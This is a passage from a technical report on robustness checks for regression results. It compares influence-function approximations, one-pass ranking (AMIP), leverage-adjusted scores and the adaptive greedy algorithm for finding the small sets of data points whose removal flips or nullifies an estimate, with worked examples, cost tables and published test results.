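Konrad and Kuschnig build their exact search on this ratio. Each removed point adds a fixed amount, x_i r_i, to the numerator and takes a fixed amount, x_i², from the denominator, so both are additive. The ratio is not. Suppose the numerator is currently W and the denominator G. Removing one more point changes the effect by

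(x_i r_i G + x_i² W) / (G (G − x_i²)).

The second term contains W, so the contribution of a point depends on which points we have already removed. A point that lies exactly on the fitted line has a residual of zero, so removing it alone has no effect, but removing it does have an effect when W is not zero. The remaining data then constrain the slope less, so the imbalance left by earlier deletions changes the slope more.

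We can apply this to the five points by measuring *x* and the outcome from their means and fitting a line through the origin, which again has slope 1. In order of *x*, the numerator contributions are −13.2, −2.8, 1.6, 0 and 14.4, and the squared deviations of *x* from its mean are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36. Removing the point at *x* = 3 alone lowers the slope by 1.6/49, or 0.03. If the point at *x* = 10 has already been removed, removing the point at *x* = 3 lowers the slope by a further 0.20, because the total reduction grows from 14.4/14 to 16/13.

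But 14.4/14 is 1.03, and the true effect of removing the point at *x* = 10 is 3.6. The ratio keeps the means of all five points, whereas a refit would also re-estimate the intercept. The same problem arises in any regression with control variables. An analyst can first regress the outcome and the variable of interest on the controls and then use the two sets of residuals, which gives the right coefficient on the full data. After a deletion, the ratio is exact only if those first-stage regressions stay fixed. Konrad and Kuschnig state their guarantee for fixed residuals. When the removed points have high leverage on the intercept or the controls, the gap can be large, as it is here, and finding its size requires a full refit.

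The ratio also requires a positive denominator, so at least one kept point must have a nonzero *x*. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest adding a small ridge penalty to the denominator if some sets violate this condition.

### Other smooth losses

Logistic regression and many other models also minimise a sum of losses, one for each point, but no single matrix inversion solves for their coefficients. The formulas then use derivatives at the full-data fit. Let g_i be the gradient of point *i*'s loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each coefficient, and let H_i be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. H is the sum of all the Hessians. The influence function, which dates from the robust statistics of the 1970s, gives

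θ − θ_{−S} ≈ −H^{-1} × (sum of g_i over *S*).

If the target is a function of the coefficients, the influence score of point *i* is minus the gradient of the target times H^{-1} g_i. When the loss is half the squared residual, g_i is −x_i r_i and H is X'X, so the score equals the least-squares score given earlier.

The approximation requires that the fit has reached a minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, that H is invertible and that the target is differentiable. With neural networks, the fit often hasn't reached a minimum and H often isn't invertible. Even when all four conditions hold, the formula is reliable only for small changes, and it fails completely for some targets. For example, Hu and colleagues note that when the target is the training loss, every point gets a score of zero because the gradient of that loss is zero at the fitted coefficients.

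The one-step Newton approximation accounts for the curvature that disappears along with the removed points:

θ − θ_{−S} ≈ −(H − sum of H_i over *S*)^{-1} × (sum of g_i over *S*).

The formula takes one step of Newton's method from the full-data fit towards the minimum of the loss on the remaining points. For a quadratic loss, one step reaches that minimum exactly, and Huang and colleagues verify that the formula gives the refitted least-squares coefficients. For other losses, the formula is accurate only if the Hessian of the loss on the remaining points is invertible and changes little between the old coefficients and the new ones.

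In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) bound the Newton error. The bound grows with *k*² and with how quickly the Hessian can change, and varies inversely with the cube of the smallest curvature of the regularised loss. They also removed groups of up to 25 per cent of the training data from logistic regressions. The Newton estimates were close to the true effects on most datasets, including for groups where the influence function was far off. The influence function usually ranked the groups correctly but underestimated their effects.

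In logistic regression, the Newton correction for a single point has the same form as in least squares. If the model gives point *i* a probability p_i, the score is a_i (y_i − p_i), with H in place of X'X, and we divide it by 1 − h_i, where h_i = p_i (1 − p_i) x_i' H^{-1} x_i. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose adding up these corrected scores to estimate the effect of removing a set, which extends leverage adjustment to other losses. On five image, text and audio datasets, with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training data removed, their estimates agreed closely with retraining, while the influence function underestimated the effect. With strong regularisation, the two estimates were nearly equal. The sets were random or grouped by similarity, not chosen to have the largest effect, and their theorem assumes that the generalised cross-leverages are small.

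The worst case gets separate treatment from Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. Earlier error bounds assumed a minimum amount of curvature for every possible value of the coefficients, which logistic regression often lacks. Theirs require it only near the result of the Newton step. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, and with *k* and *d* much smaller than √*n*, they find these rates, up to logarithmic factors:

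| Sets of size *k* | Error of the Newton step | Gap between the Newton step and the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random sets | kd/n² | (k^{3/2} d^{1/2} + k^{1/2} d^{3/2})/n² |
| Worst set | (k² + kd)/n² | (k² + k^{1/2} d^{3/2})/n² |

When *d* is much larger than *k*, the gap in the right-hand column is larger by a factor of about √(d/k), so the Newton step is clearly more accurate, even for the worst set. When *k* is much larger than *d*, the Newton step keeps a similar advantage on random sets, but for the worst set both entries are of order k²/n². An audit that deletes fifty rows from the data for a logistic regression with five coefficients is closer to the second case, so the theory gives no reason to expect the Newton step to do much better there.

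### What one round of scoring costs

The table gives the approximate number of multiplications needed to score every point once, after fitting the model to the full data. The middle column uses 16,500 points and ten coefficients.

| Method | Least squares | Example | Other smooth losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit without each point | n²d² | 27 billion | *n* complete fits |
| Exact deletion formula | nd² | 1.65 million | One-step Newton: about nd² if each H_i has rank one, otherwise up to nd³ |
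| Influence scores | nd + d² | 165,000 | One Hessian inverse and *n* gradients |

The exact formula takes more computation than influence scores because each leverage requires about d² multiplications. One matrix inverse serves for all the points, so the total is lower than the nd³ given by Huang and colleagues, which allows for a separate matrix calculation at each point. Fitting a least-squares model already takes about nd² steps, so computing the exact single-point effects at most roughly doubles the total, and there is little reason to use influence scores instead. Influence scores make more sense for models whose Hessians take a lot of computation, and for targets such as a *t*-statistic that have no simple deletion formula. A search that updates its scores after each removal must repeat the scoring computation every time.

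### When leverage is close to 1

As leverage approaches 1, the exact formula divides one tiny number by another. At a leverage of exactly 1, the point's residual is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. This happens when the remaining data cannot determine some coefficient, as when the point is the only observation from a country that has its own dummy variable.

When the leverage h_i is just below 1, rounding makes the computed value of 1 − h_i inaccurate. If we moved the fifth point of the example out to *x* = 10^6, 1 − h_i would be about 5 × 10^−12. Standard double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10^−16 apart, so subtracting the leverage from 1 leaves four or five correct digits at best. At *x* = 10^8 it leaves almost none. Inverting X'X adds to the error, because a matrix with such unequal entries magnifies rounding errors. Huang and colleagues tested a regression with one outlier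 at *x* = *y* = 10^6, and the exact score still predicted the refitted slope of −1.000 correctly, but this kind of result depends on how the software computes the leverage.

It is safer to centre and rescale the variables first and to compute leverages from a QR decomposition of X, which avoids forming X'X. If 1 − h_i is tiny for some point, say below 10^−8, the model should be refitted without that point instead of using the formula. For a set S, the smallest eigenvalue of I − M_S should be checked, because it can be close to zero even when every individual leverage is small. For example, ten identical points with a leverage of 0.0999 each give a smallest eigenvalue of only 0.001.

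## Ranking points once and removing the top of the list

The cheapest search scores every point once on the full data and removes the points with the highest scores. Broderick and colleagues proposed it under the name Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP) and published an R package for it called zaminfluence. Later papers use both names. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the model to all *n* points.
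2. Compute each point's influence score for the target.
3. Sort the points by score, in the direction of interest.
4. Select the *k* highest, skipping any score that is zero or negative, and add them up. The sum is the predicted change.
5. Refit the model without the selected points to find the actual change.

### Why a linear approximation reduces the search to a sort

Every point starts with a weight of 1, and deleting it sets the weight to 0. The target is a function of all *n* weights, and the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function with a linear one, in which deleting point *i* always changes the target by the same amount, called its influence score. The predicted effect of deleting *k* points is then the sum of their scores, which is largest for the *k* points with the highest scores.

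The same sorted list can be used for any number of removed points *k*. To estimate the stability, we go down the list until the running total reaches the required change. But because every set comes from the same list, the set selected for *k* points is always part of the set selected for *k* + 1, whereas the true most influential sets may not be nested.

In the five-point example, the influence scores for the slope are −0.264, −0.056, 0.032, 0 and 0.288, in order of *x*. With a budget of two, the method removes the points at *x* = 10 and *x* = 3 and predicts that the slope will fall by 0.32, from 1 to 0.68. The slope after refitting is −2.71, so the method badly underestimates the effect of removing this pair. The pair is a good choice, though not the best one.

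The estimate of stability is also wrong. The positive scores add up to only 0.32, so the running total never reaches 1 and, according to the method, no number of deletions can flip the sign, when in fact deleting one point is enough. Broderick and colleagues warn against reading such a result literally and instead take it to mean that no small share of the data can produce the change. Even this reading is unsafe when some points have high leverage.

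### The predicted change and the refitted change

The predicted change is an approximation and can be wrong, but refitting the model without the *k* selected points gives the actual change. This is a lower bound on the largest effect that removing *k* points can have, however poor the approximation used to select them.

Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a method can miss a set that overturns the conclusion. In a failure without re-run, the method predicts that no such set exists within the budget. In a failure with re-run, the conclusion also holds after refitting without the points the method selected. The five-point example is a failure without re-run but not with re-run. Refitting takes only one more analysis, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it.

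When Broderick and colleagues examined several economics papers, refitting usually confirmed the predicted changes. One paper studied the Oregon Medicaid experiment, in which the state offered health insurance to people on low incomes by lottery. For seven health outcomes and two estimation methods, they attempted three changes to each estimate: flipping its sign, removing its significance, and making it significant in the opposite direction. The refit produced the intended change in 40 of the 42 cases. In the other two, the sign flipped but the estimate fell just short of significance. For example, the estimated effect of insurance on the probability of reporting better than poor health was 0.099, more than five times its standard error. Deleting 155 people, 0.66 per cent of the sample, brought it to −0.003.

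### Correcting the scores for leverage

Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed ranking points by their exact single-point effects instead. In least squares, this means dividing each influence score by 1 − h_i. Huang and colleagues call this variant Additive One-Exact, and Hu and colleagues call it Leverage-Adjusted Greedy Selection (LAGS).

In the five-point example, the adjusted scores of the points at *x* = 10 and *x* = 3 are 3.60 and 0.04. The predicted slope is −2.64, close to the refitted −2.71. For least squares with a budget of one, the variant always finds the best point to remove, because its scores are exact.

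When more points are removed, the ranking method still adds up their individual scores and ignores cross-leverage. Hu and colleagues note that the ranking is correct if all cross-leverages are zero, but no useful regression meets this condition. A point's leverage equals its own square plus the sum of its squared cross-leverages with all other points, so if every cross-leverage were zero, every leverage would be either 0 or 1. At best, the cross-leverages among influential points are small.

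### A distant outlier

Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point at *x* = *y* = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is 1.000 with the added point and −1.000 without it. The plain ranking removes one of the ordinary points instead, which leaves the slope at 0.999.

The outlier's influence score is the product of two factors that both shrink as the point moves away. The first is how much the line tilts when the point's outcome rises by one unit, which is about 1/*x* at a large distance *x*. The second is the residual, which also shrinks roughly as 1/*x* because the line passes closer to the point. The score therefore falls as 1/*x*². At a distance of a million, the residual is 0.002 and the score is about 2 × 10^−9, although the true effect is 2. The ordinary points' scores fall only as 1/*x*, and the highest of them is about 8 × 10^−9 at the same distance.

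The ranking goes wrong only when the outlier is extremely far away. An outlier at *x* = *y* = 10,000 still had the highest score. The predicted change becomes inaccurate at much smaller distances. With the outlier at 100, its score was 0.16, but its true effect was 1.85.

Huang and colleagues prove that the score of such an outlier tends to zero as long as the rest of the data determine the coefficients. In regressions with two or more coefficients, the score of another point generally tends to a nonzero limit, so the outlier eventually drops below it. With one coefficient and no intercept, all the scores tend to zero together, and the plain ranking did find the outlier in that version of the test.

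This kind of mistake can happen without an extreme outlier. Hu and colleagues consider data that fit a linear model perfectly except at two points, where the target is a prediction between those two points. If the two points have different leverages, the plain ranking selects the wrong one for some ratio of their errors. Dividing by 1 − h_i corrects the mistake in both cases.

### Clusters and amplification

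Leverage adjustment does little for a cluster, as the ten identical points in the previous section showed. By the formula of Hu and colleagues, removing all *c* copies of a point with leverage *h* has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than *c*, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches 1/*c*. They call this amplification. If we remove one copy, the others keep the fit almost where it was, and it moves freely only when all of them are gone.

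Amplification can also make the ranking select the wrong set. Suppose the data contain those ten identical points, each with a leverage of 0.09 and an influence score of 1, and a second cluster of ten identical points, each with a leverage of 0.001 and a score of 2. With a budget of ten, both versions of the ranking select the second cluster, which changes the target by about 20, while removing the first cluster would change it by 100. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever two clusters of equal size have different leverages, there is some ratio between their errors for which the leverage-adjusted ranking fails in this way.

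In the simplest form of masking, two points hide each other's effect completely. Huang and colleagues place a pair of points at almost the same spot in a regression through the origin and move both far away. The sum of their exact single-point effects tends to zero, because whichever point remains still determines the slope. But the effect of removing both tends to the difference between the slope through the pair and the slope through the other data.

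### Cancellation

Removing a second point can also partly reverse the effect of removing the first. Suppose the target for the same five points is now the predicted outcome at *x* = 3, which is 5.6 on the full data. Removing only the point at *x* = 10 lowers the prediction by 2.4, and removing only the point at *x* = 1 lowers it by 1.85. These are the two largest single-point effects, so the leverage-adjusted ranking selects this pair and predicts a fall of 4.25. Refitting without both points lowers the prediction by only 2.27, less than removing the point at *x* = 10 alone.

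This again happens because the residual at *x* = 1 changes sign. Without the point at *x* = 10, the line passes 0.4 units above the point at *x* = 1, so that point now lowers the prediction instead of raising it.

The best pair to remove for this target is *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Removing them lowers the prediction by 4.32. The plain influence scores happen to rank these two points first, so correcting for leverage made the choice worse.

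Hu and colleagues define cancellation as occurring when a set has a smaller effect than one of its subsets. They prove that for any two points with a nonzero cross-leverage, some ratio between their errors makes the leverage-adjusted ranking fail with a budget of two. As with their other theorems, only these two points deviate from a perfect fit, and the target depends on the same ratio. They stress that their negative results depend on the choice of target, though the failures persist for a range of similar targets.

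### Six tests of the ranking

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on three artificial and three real datasets. In each dataset, at least one method finds a set of at most 1 per cent of the points whose deletion flips the sign of a coefficient. Two of the other methods solve optimization problems: NetApprox, an approximate algorithm by Moitra and Rohatgi, and an integer program that Daniel Freund and Samuel Hopkins wrote for a commercial solver. The solver starts either from scratch or from a good approximate solution (a warm start).

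| Data | Deletions that flip the sign | Coefficient before and after | Plain ranking: predicted, then refitted | Methods that failed even after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.999, 0.999 | Plain ranking; integer program from scratch |
| Two populations | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52, −0.99 | 0.46, 0.28 | Both rankings; integer program from scratch |
| Ill-conditioned data | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40, −1.04 | 6.72, 5.38 | Both rankings; integer program from scratch |
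| Gene expression | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536, −0.003 | 0.451, 0.355 | Both rankings; integer program with and without warm start |
| House prices | 3 of 340 | 207.8, −6.7 | 67.9, 39.8 | Both rankings |
| Bird measurements | 1 of about 130 | −0.69, 0.40 | −0.40, 0.40 | NetApprox; integer program with and without warm start |

The adaptive greedy algorithm with exact single-point effects passed all six tests. The table takes the full-data slopes for the two-population and ill-conditioned data from the paper's main text; the appendix gives them as 0.59 and 8.45.

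In the two-population data, 1,000 points lie around the line *y* = −*x*, close to *x* = 0, and ten more around *y* = 40 − *x*, close to *x* = 25. The slope is negative within each group but positive overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Removing the top ten points under either ranking took out eight of the ten outlying points and two ordinary ones.

The design explains why they missed two. The outlying group lies 40 units above the line that fits the other points. Each of the ten has a leverage of about 0.096, so together they pull the full-data line to within about 1.6 units of the group's average. The noise in the outcomes has a standard deviation of 1, so one or two of the ten are likely to fall on or below the line, with scores near zero or negative. Leaving two of them in the data keeps the slope at 0.28. By the formula for identical copies, removing all ten would have more than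 two hundred times the effect of removing one.

The ill-conditioned data have the same problem. The 1,000 ordinary points show no trend and have almost no spread in *x*, so on their own they barely determine a slope. Ten points near *x* = −1 supply nearly all the spread, and each has a leverage of about 0.09. Huang and colleagues adapted this test from an artificial example by Moitra and Rohatgi, adding noise to make it more realistic.

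One of the real datasets contains gene-expression data from single cells in the visual cortex of mice. The regression relates the expression of one gene, *Gad1*, to that of another, *Vip*, which is zero in 99.5 per cent of the cells. About 330 cells therefore supply almost all the information about the slope. With a budget of 656 deletions, nearly four times as many as necessary, the rankings still left the coefficient at 0.355. At least about half of the deleted cells must have had no *Vip* expression. The integer program also failed. From scratch it selected 1,712 cells, far over the budget, and with a warm start it selected 172 cells whose removal left the coefficient just above zero.

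The housing data, from Ames, Iowa, relate sale price to swimming pool area. Most houses have no pool, so a few houses with pools determine the slope. Huang and colleagues dropped some of the houses without pools so that three houses would make up about 1 per cent of the data. They report that both rankings also fail on the full data with a budget of 0.2 per cent.

In the bird data, removing a single saltmarsh sparrow with an unusual record changes the sign of the coefficient on head length. Both rankings selected this bird. The plain ranking predicted that the coefficient would stay negative, at −0.40, and only the refit showed the change to +0.40. NetApprox selected the wrong bird, and the integer program selected four birds, more than the budget allowed.

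Huang and colleagues were looking for failures, so these tests do not measure how often the rankings fail in practice. Huang and colleagues also describe two datasets, on shrubs and on trees, where every method found a set of points whose removal flips the sign after refitting.

### When the ranking is accurate

Plain ranking applies to far more models than most other methods. It requires that the estimates solve a set of smooth equations in which each data point contributes one term. This covers least squares, instrumental variables, maximum likelihood, the generalized method of moments and some approximate Bayesian methods. The target can include a standard error, so the method can search for removals that make a result lose significance as well as removals that flip its sign. Software can compute the necessary derivatives automatically.

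Ranking the points once is also fast. With 75,000 points and 50 coefficients, Huang and colleagues computed the plain ranking in 0.03 seconds on a laptop and the leverage-adjusted version in 0.05 seconds.

When no point has unusual leverage, the predictions are accurate for small sets. Broderick and colleagues simulated a regression with 5,000 points and normally distributed variables. The predicted change closely matched the actual change after refitting as long as they removed less than about 2.5 per cent of the data.

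The approximation is less reliable when the target has a boundary. For example, a variance cannot be negative, but a linear approximation can predict a negative value. Using the logarithm of the variance sometimes helps, though Broderick and colleagues found a case where it did not.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Broderick and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small share α, removing any set of up to that share of the data changes the true result by at most C₂√α, and the linear approximation's error is at most C₁α. The bound on the error therefore shrinks faster than the bound on the change as α falls. The theorem assumes that the estimating equations are smooth, that their derivatives do not change too quickly near the full-data estimate, and that the equations stay far from the point where they no longer have a unique solution.

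The constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on an infinite sample, but Broderick and colleagues do not expect them to be useful in practice, because the proof uses many loose inequalities. The theorem may require α to be smaller than 1/*n*, and then it does not cover removing even one point. The theorem explains why the method works when the share of points removed is small, but it cannot guarantee that the method is accurate in a particular analysis.

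For generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that the method is statistically consistent and gives finite-sample bounds. Hu and colleagues object that this consistency does not directly address the actual effect of removing the points. Rubinstein and Hopkins's bounds for logistic regression, given in the previous section, do cover the worst set.

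In least squares, the exact formula for removing a set gives a bound that we can calculate. Let *L* be the sum of the leverages in the set. If *L* is below 1, the true removal effect differs from the sum of the influence scores by at most

L/(1 − L) × √(sum of a_i²) × √(sum of r_i²),

where both sums run over the removed points, and a_i is the change in the target when the outcome of point *i* rises by one unit. For ten points with leverages of 0.003, the factor L/(1 − L) is about 0.03, so the prediction will be close unless the scores nearly cancel out. For the ten outlying points in the two-population data, the factor is about 25, and the bound is useless.

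### Warning signs

High leverage is the easiest warning sign to check, and every artificial test in which the rankings failed had high-leverage points. A leverage of only 0.096 is nearly fifty times the average in the two-population data. Huang and colleagues recommend plotting the data, and a scatter plot clearly shows the troublesome points in most of their examples. With many explanatory variables, a plot of residuals against leverages is more practical.

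Clusters are harder to spot because each member may have only moderate leverage. The cross-leverage of two points is at most the square root of the product of their leverages, so a cluster can cause serious problems only if its leverages have a large sum. It is worth checking whether points very similar to the removed ones remain in the data.

A large gap between the predicted and the refitted change shows that the linear approximation is inaccurate. In five of the six tests, the refitted change was larger than the predicted one. It was 20 per cent larger for the houses and almost four times as large for the birds. The exception was the test with the distant outlier, where the plain ranking removed an ordinary point and correctly predicted almost no change, so only the leverages indicated a problem. When there is a gap, the simplest next step is to recompute the scores on the remaining data,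 because points that the removed ones were masking may now rank first.

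## Removing points one at a time and re-scoring: the adaptive greedy algorithm

The adaptive greedy algorithm removes only the highest-scoring point, recalculates every score on the remaining data, and then chooses the next point. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested this kind of stepwise deletion in *Regression Diagnostics* (1980) to deal with masking. Kuschnig and colleagues say the book outlined the idea but did not explore it in detail. They turned it into a search for the smallest set of points whose removal produces a chosen change in a regression result.

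### The procedure and its options

1. Fit the model to all *n* points, and choose the direction in which the target should move.
2. Score each remaining point by how far its removal would move the target in that direction.
3. Remove the point with the highest score.
4. Refit the model, or update the old fit with the formulas below.
5. Return to step 2 unless a stopping rule applies.
6. Refit from scratch without the removed points, and report the change in the target.

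The analyst first chooses a type of score, which for least squares should be the exact single-point effect, a_i r_i/(1 − h_i). Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with exact scores and with influence scores. With influence scores, it passed five of the six tests described in the previous section. It failed on the distant outlier because the budget there was one point, and the algorithm's first choice is always the same as the plain ranking's.

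For most other models, scoring a point exactly requires fully refitting the model without it. Removing 16 points from 16,500 would then take about 264,000 fits. With influence scores, the algorithm needs only one fit per round.

The second choice is how many points to remove before re-scoring. Kuschnig and colleagues let the analyst remove a batch of *t* points per round, which divides the number of rounds by *t*. If the batch is as large as the budget, the algorithm becomes one-pass ranking. Smaller batches still ignore interactions between points in the same batch, but to a lesser degree. With least squares, re-scoring is so fast that batches are rarely worth the loss of accuracy. They make more sense for models that are slow to retrain, and Hu and colleagues used batches of five for a neural network.

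The stopping rule depends on the version of the problem:

- **Fixed budget:** stop after *k* removals. If the budget means "at most *k*", also stop when no score is positive, because removing any one further point would not help.
- **Stability:** stop when the target has changed by the required amount, for example when the coefficient changes sign. The number of removed points is then an upper bound on the stability.
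- **Significance:** stop when the relevant end of the confidence interval, recalculated in every round, crosses zero.

A single run to *k* = 100 also gives a set for every smaller budget.

### An example with four points

Suppose we fit a line through the origin to the four points below and want to lower its slope, which is 1. A positive score means that removing the point lowers the slope.

| Point | *x* | *y* | Residual | Leverage | Exact score | Residual without P | Exact score without P |
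|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.286 | – | – |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.069 | 2.29 | 0.114 |
| R | 4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.057 | 1.34 | 1.074 |
| F | 2 | −2.4 | −4.4 | 0.13 | −0.338 | −3.83 | −0.450 |

With a budget of two, one-pass ranking removes P and Q, and the slope falls to 0.6. The plain influence scores give the same order, so leverage adjustment makes no difference here.

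The greedy algorithm also removes P first, which lowers the slope to 0.71. R's score then rises from 0.057 to 1.074, while Q's rises only to 0.114. The algorithm removes R next, and the slope falls to −0.36, the lowest that removing any two of the four points can produce.

R has the highest leverage of the four points, but its score is low at first because the line passes only 0.2 units below it. Without P, the line drops and R lies 1.34 units above it. R then exerts most of the upward pull on the line, countering the downward pull of F, which lies far below.

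The one-coefficient formula of Konrad and Kuschnig, given earlier, splits R's new score into 0.16 from R's original residual and 0.91 from the imbalance left by removing P. That imbalance has a larger effect on the slope once R is also removed and no longer constrains the line.

In this example, the choice of method also affects the estimate of stability. No single removal lowers the slope by more than 0.29, so flipping its sign requires removing at least two points, and the greedy algorithm finds two that are enough. An analyst who removes points in the order of the original ranking, refitting after each removal, has to remove three (P, Q and R) before the sign changes.

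### Updating the scores without refitting

The deletion formulas given earlier also yield the new scores. Multiplying the change in the coefficients, (X'X)^{-1} x_i r_i/(1 − h_i), by x_j' gives the fall in the fitted value of another point *j* after the removal of point *i*. The outcome of point *j* stays the same, so its residual rises by the same amount:

new r_j = r_j + h_ij r_i / (1 − h_i).

For the leverage, we multiply the Sherman–Morrison formula for the new inverse by x_j' on the left and x_j on the right:

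new h_j = h_j + h_ij² / (1 − h_i).

The same inverse gives the last part of the score:

new a_j = a_j + a_i h_ij / (1 − h_i).

In the four-point example, the cross-leverage of P and R is 3 × 4/30 = 0.4. Removing P therefore raises R's residual from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.4 × 2/0.7 = 1.34. R's leverage rises from 0.53 to 0.76, and its a_j rises from 0.133 to 0.190. R's new score is 0.190 × 1.343/(1 − 0.762) = 1.07, which matches the table.

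The formulas show how masking and cancellation arise. Removing a point with a positive residual raises the residuals of points with positive cross-leverage with it and lowers those of points with negative cross-leverage. A residual near zero can therefore become large, as R's did, or a positive one can become negative. Leverages can only rise, because the added term is a square divided by a positive number.

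The leverages of the remaining points still add up to the number of coefficients, *d*. In the example, the leverages after removing P are 0.05, 0.76 and 0.19, which add up to 1. Checking this sum after each round is a simple way to detect programming mistakes and accumulated rounding errors.

### What the search costs

All three updates use the cross-leverages between the removed point and the remaining ones. To find them, we multiply the current inverse of X'X by x_i, which takes d² multiplications, and then multiply the result by each x_j', which takes about *nd* in total. Updating the inverse takes about another d². Since *n* is larger than *d*, each round takes O(nd) operations. The first fit and the first set of leverages take O(nd²), so the whole search of *k* rounds takes O(nd² + knd).

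The program should calculate the cross-leverages for one removed point at a time. A table of all pairwise cross-leverages for 75,000 points would have 5.6 billion entries and take up 45 gigabytes in double precision.

The next table compares four ways to run the same search on an example with 75,000 points, 50 coefficients and a budget of 750 removals (1 per cent). The counts ignore constant factors.

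| Work in each round | Total for *k* rounds | Multiplications in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the model without each candidate | kn²d² | 10,500 trillion |
| Carry out a separate matrix calculation for each candidate | knd³ | 7 trillion |
| Refit once and apply the exact deletion formula to every point | knd² | 141 billion |
| Update residuals, leverages and target terms | nd² + knd | 3 billion |

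Huang and colleagues give the running time of the greedy algorithm with exact scores as O(αN²P³). In this report's notation, *N* is *n*, *P* is *d* and αN is *k*, so this is the second row of the table. It is higher than the last row because their count assumes a separate matrix calculation for every candidate, as it does for one-pass scoring, and assumes that each round starts from scratch. The update formulas reuse the previous round's leverages.

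Their timings suggest that the bound is too pessimistic. By their formulas, the greedy search should take about *d* times as long with exact scores as with influence scores, or 50 times as long in their largest test. It took only 20 per cent longer.

With the update formulas, rounding errors build up from round to round, especially when the algorithm removes points with leverage close to 1. Recomputing everything from the remaining data every hundred rounds or so keeps the errors small and adds little to the total time. Kuschnig and colleagues also point to methods that update the QR decomposition directly, which is more stable than updating the inverse.

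### Measured running times

Huang and colleagues timed the methods on simulated data with 75,000 points, using Python on a laptop.

| Method | Coefficients | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 50 | 0.03 |
| Leverage-adjusted ranking | 50 | 0.05 |
| Greedy with influence scores | 50 | 62.8 |
| Greedy with exact scores | 50 | 75.5 |
| Integer program from scratch | 50 | 238 |
| NetApprox | 50 | 3,590 |
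| Integer program with a warm start | 10 | 3,968 |

The greedy algorithm with exact scores took roughly 1,500 times as long as a single pass with the same scores, but it was about 47 times as fast as NetApprox, which took almost an hour. The integer program with a warm start took more than an hour with only ten coefficients, and Huang and colleagues did not run it on much larger problems.

They recommend the greedy algorithm with exact scores whenever the computation is feasible, and expect it to take not much longer than a minute on datasets up to this size. Many datasets are much smaller. Konrad and Kuschnig ran the greedy algorithm on regressions with one explanatory variable, and it removed 50 of 10,000 points in 0.2 seconds. One-pass ranking is still useful for very large datasets and for models that take hours to fit.

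### Simulations with groups that mask each other

Kuschnig and colleagues first illustrate the algorithm with 50 points and one explanatory variable. Three points far to the right strongly affect the slope, and every method removes them first. These three points mask a second group of influential points, which one-pass ranking does not reach until it has removed at least 35 of the 50 points. The greedy algorithm starts removing the second group with the fourth point.

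They then simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 points for each of four designs. In the first, all points follow a line with slope 1 and the explanatory variable has a standard normal distribution. The second gives ten of the points a wider spread in *x*. The third places ten points around *x* = 7, with a slope that varies around 1.5. The fourth moves five of those ten points out to around *x* = 10, with a slope that varies around 2, so the two groups of five can mask each other.

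The table shows how often the greedy algorithm's set changed the slope more than the one-pass ranking's set, as measured by refitting. The two methods tied in all other datasets.

| Design | 2 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unusual points | 6.4% | 42.7% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| Ten points with a wider spread in *x* | 17.6% | 71.5% | 96.8% | 100% |
| One group of ten | 7.9% | 54.3% | 94.8% | 100% |
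| Two groups of five | 8.6% | 22.6% | 99.6% | 100% |

The last row shows the effect of masking most clearly. After five removals, the methods usually tie because both have found the first group. After ten, the greedy algorithm does better in nearly every dataset because one-pass ranking misses the second group. Designs with five explanatory variables, smaller groups or larger samples gave similar results.

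These percentages show how often each method won, but not by how much. In the design with no unusual points, the greedy algorithm usually won after ten removals, but the average slopes for the two methods were close. The simulations compare the methods only with each other, so they do not show how close the greedy sets come to the best possible ones. Konrad and Kuschnig later made that comparison for regressions with one coefficient and found that the greedy algorithm usually came close to the largest possible effect, though often with a different set of points.

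### Why re-scoring finds a whole cluster

In the two-population data of Huang and colleagues, the greedy algorithm removed exactly the ten outlying points, including the two that both rankings missed.

The difference follows from the update formulas. Each removal weakens the group's pull on the line, so the gap between the line and the group's centre grows from about 1.6 units with all ten members to about 3 with five left and more than 11 with one left. The noise has a standard deviation of only 1, so even the lowest members soon lie well above the line and have high scores.

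The same process works in the gene-expression data, where both rankings also failed.

### Poverty rates across countries

Kuschnig and colleagues also applied the algorithm to research on whether poverty rates fall faster in countries that start out poorer. In 2012, Martin Ravallion had found no such convergence among 89 countries. The algorithm identified five countries whose removal makes convergence statistically significant: Belarus, Latvia, Ukraine, Poland and Russia. All five started with very low poverty rates. Ravallion's regression used logarithms, which turn small absolute changes at low rates into large growth rates.

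A second regression used absolute changes in poverty and newer data from 124 countries, and it showed clear convergence. Here the methods gave very different impressions of how robust the result is:

- Adding up the original scores, without refitting, did not predict a reversal even after more than half of the countries were gone.
- Following the original ranking but refitting the model reversed the result after 64 removals.
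- The greedy algorithm reversed it after 26 removals.

Kuschnig and colleagues conclude that changing the sign requires removing at least 20 per cent of the countries. The search does not prove this, because 26 is only an upper bound on the stability and a smaller set might exist. But the result shows how much one-pass ranking can overstate robustness, even with a refit.

### Predictions for concrete and waveforms

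An analyst may also want to know which training points most affect a particular prediction. Hu and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm for this purpose on two public datasets, setting aside 50 random test points from each. For each test point, they searched for sets of up to 100 training points whose removal would most change the model's output, then retrained the model without them to measure the actual change.

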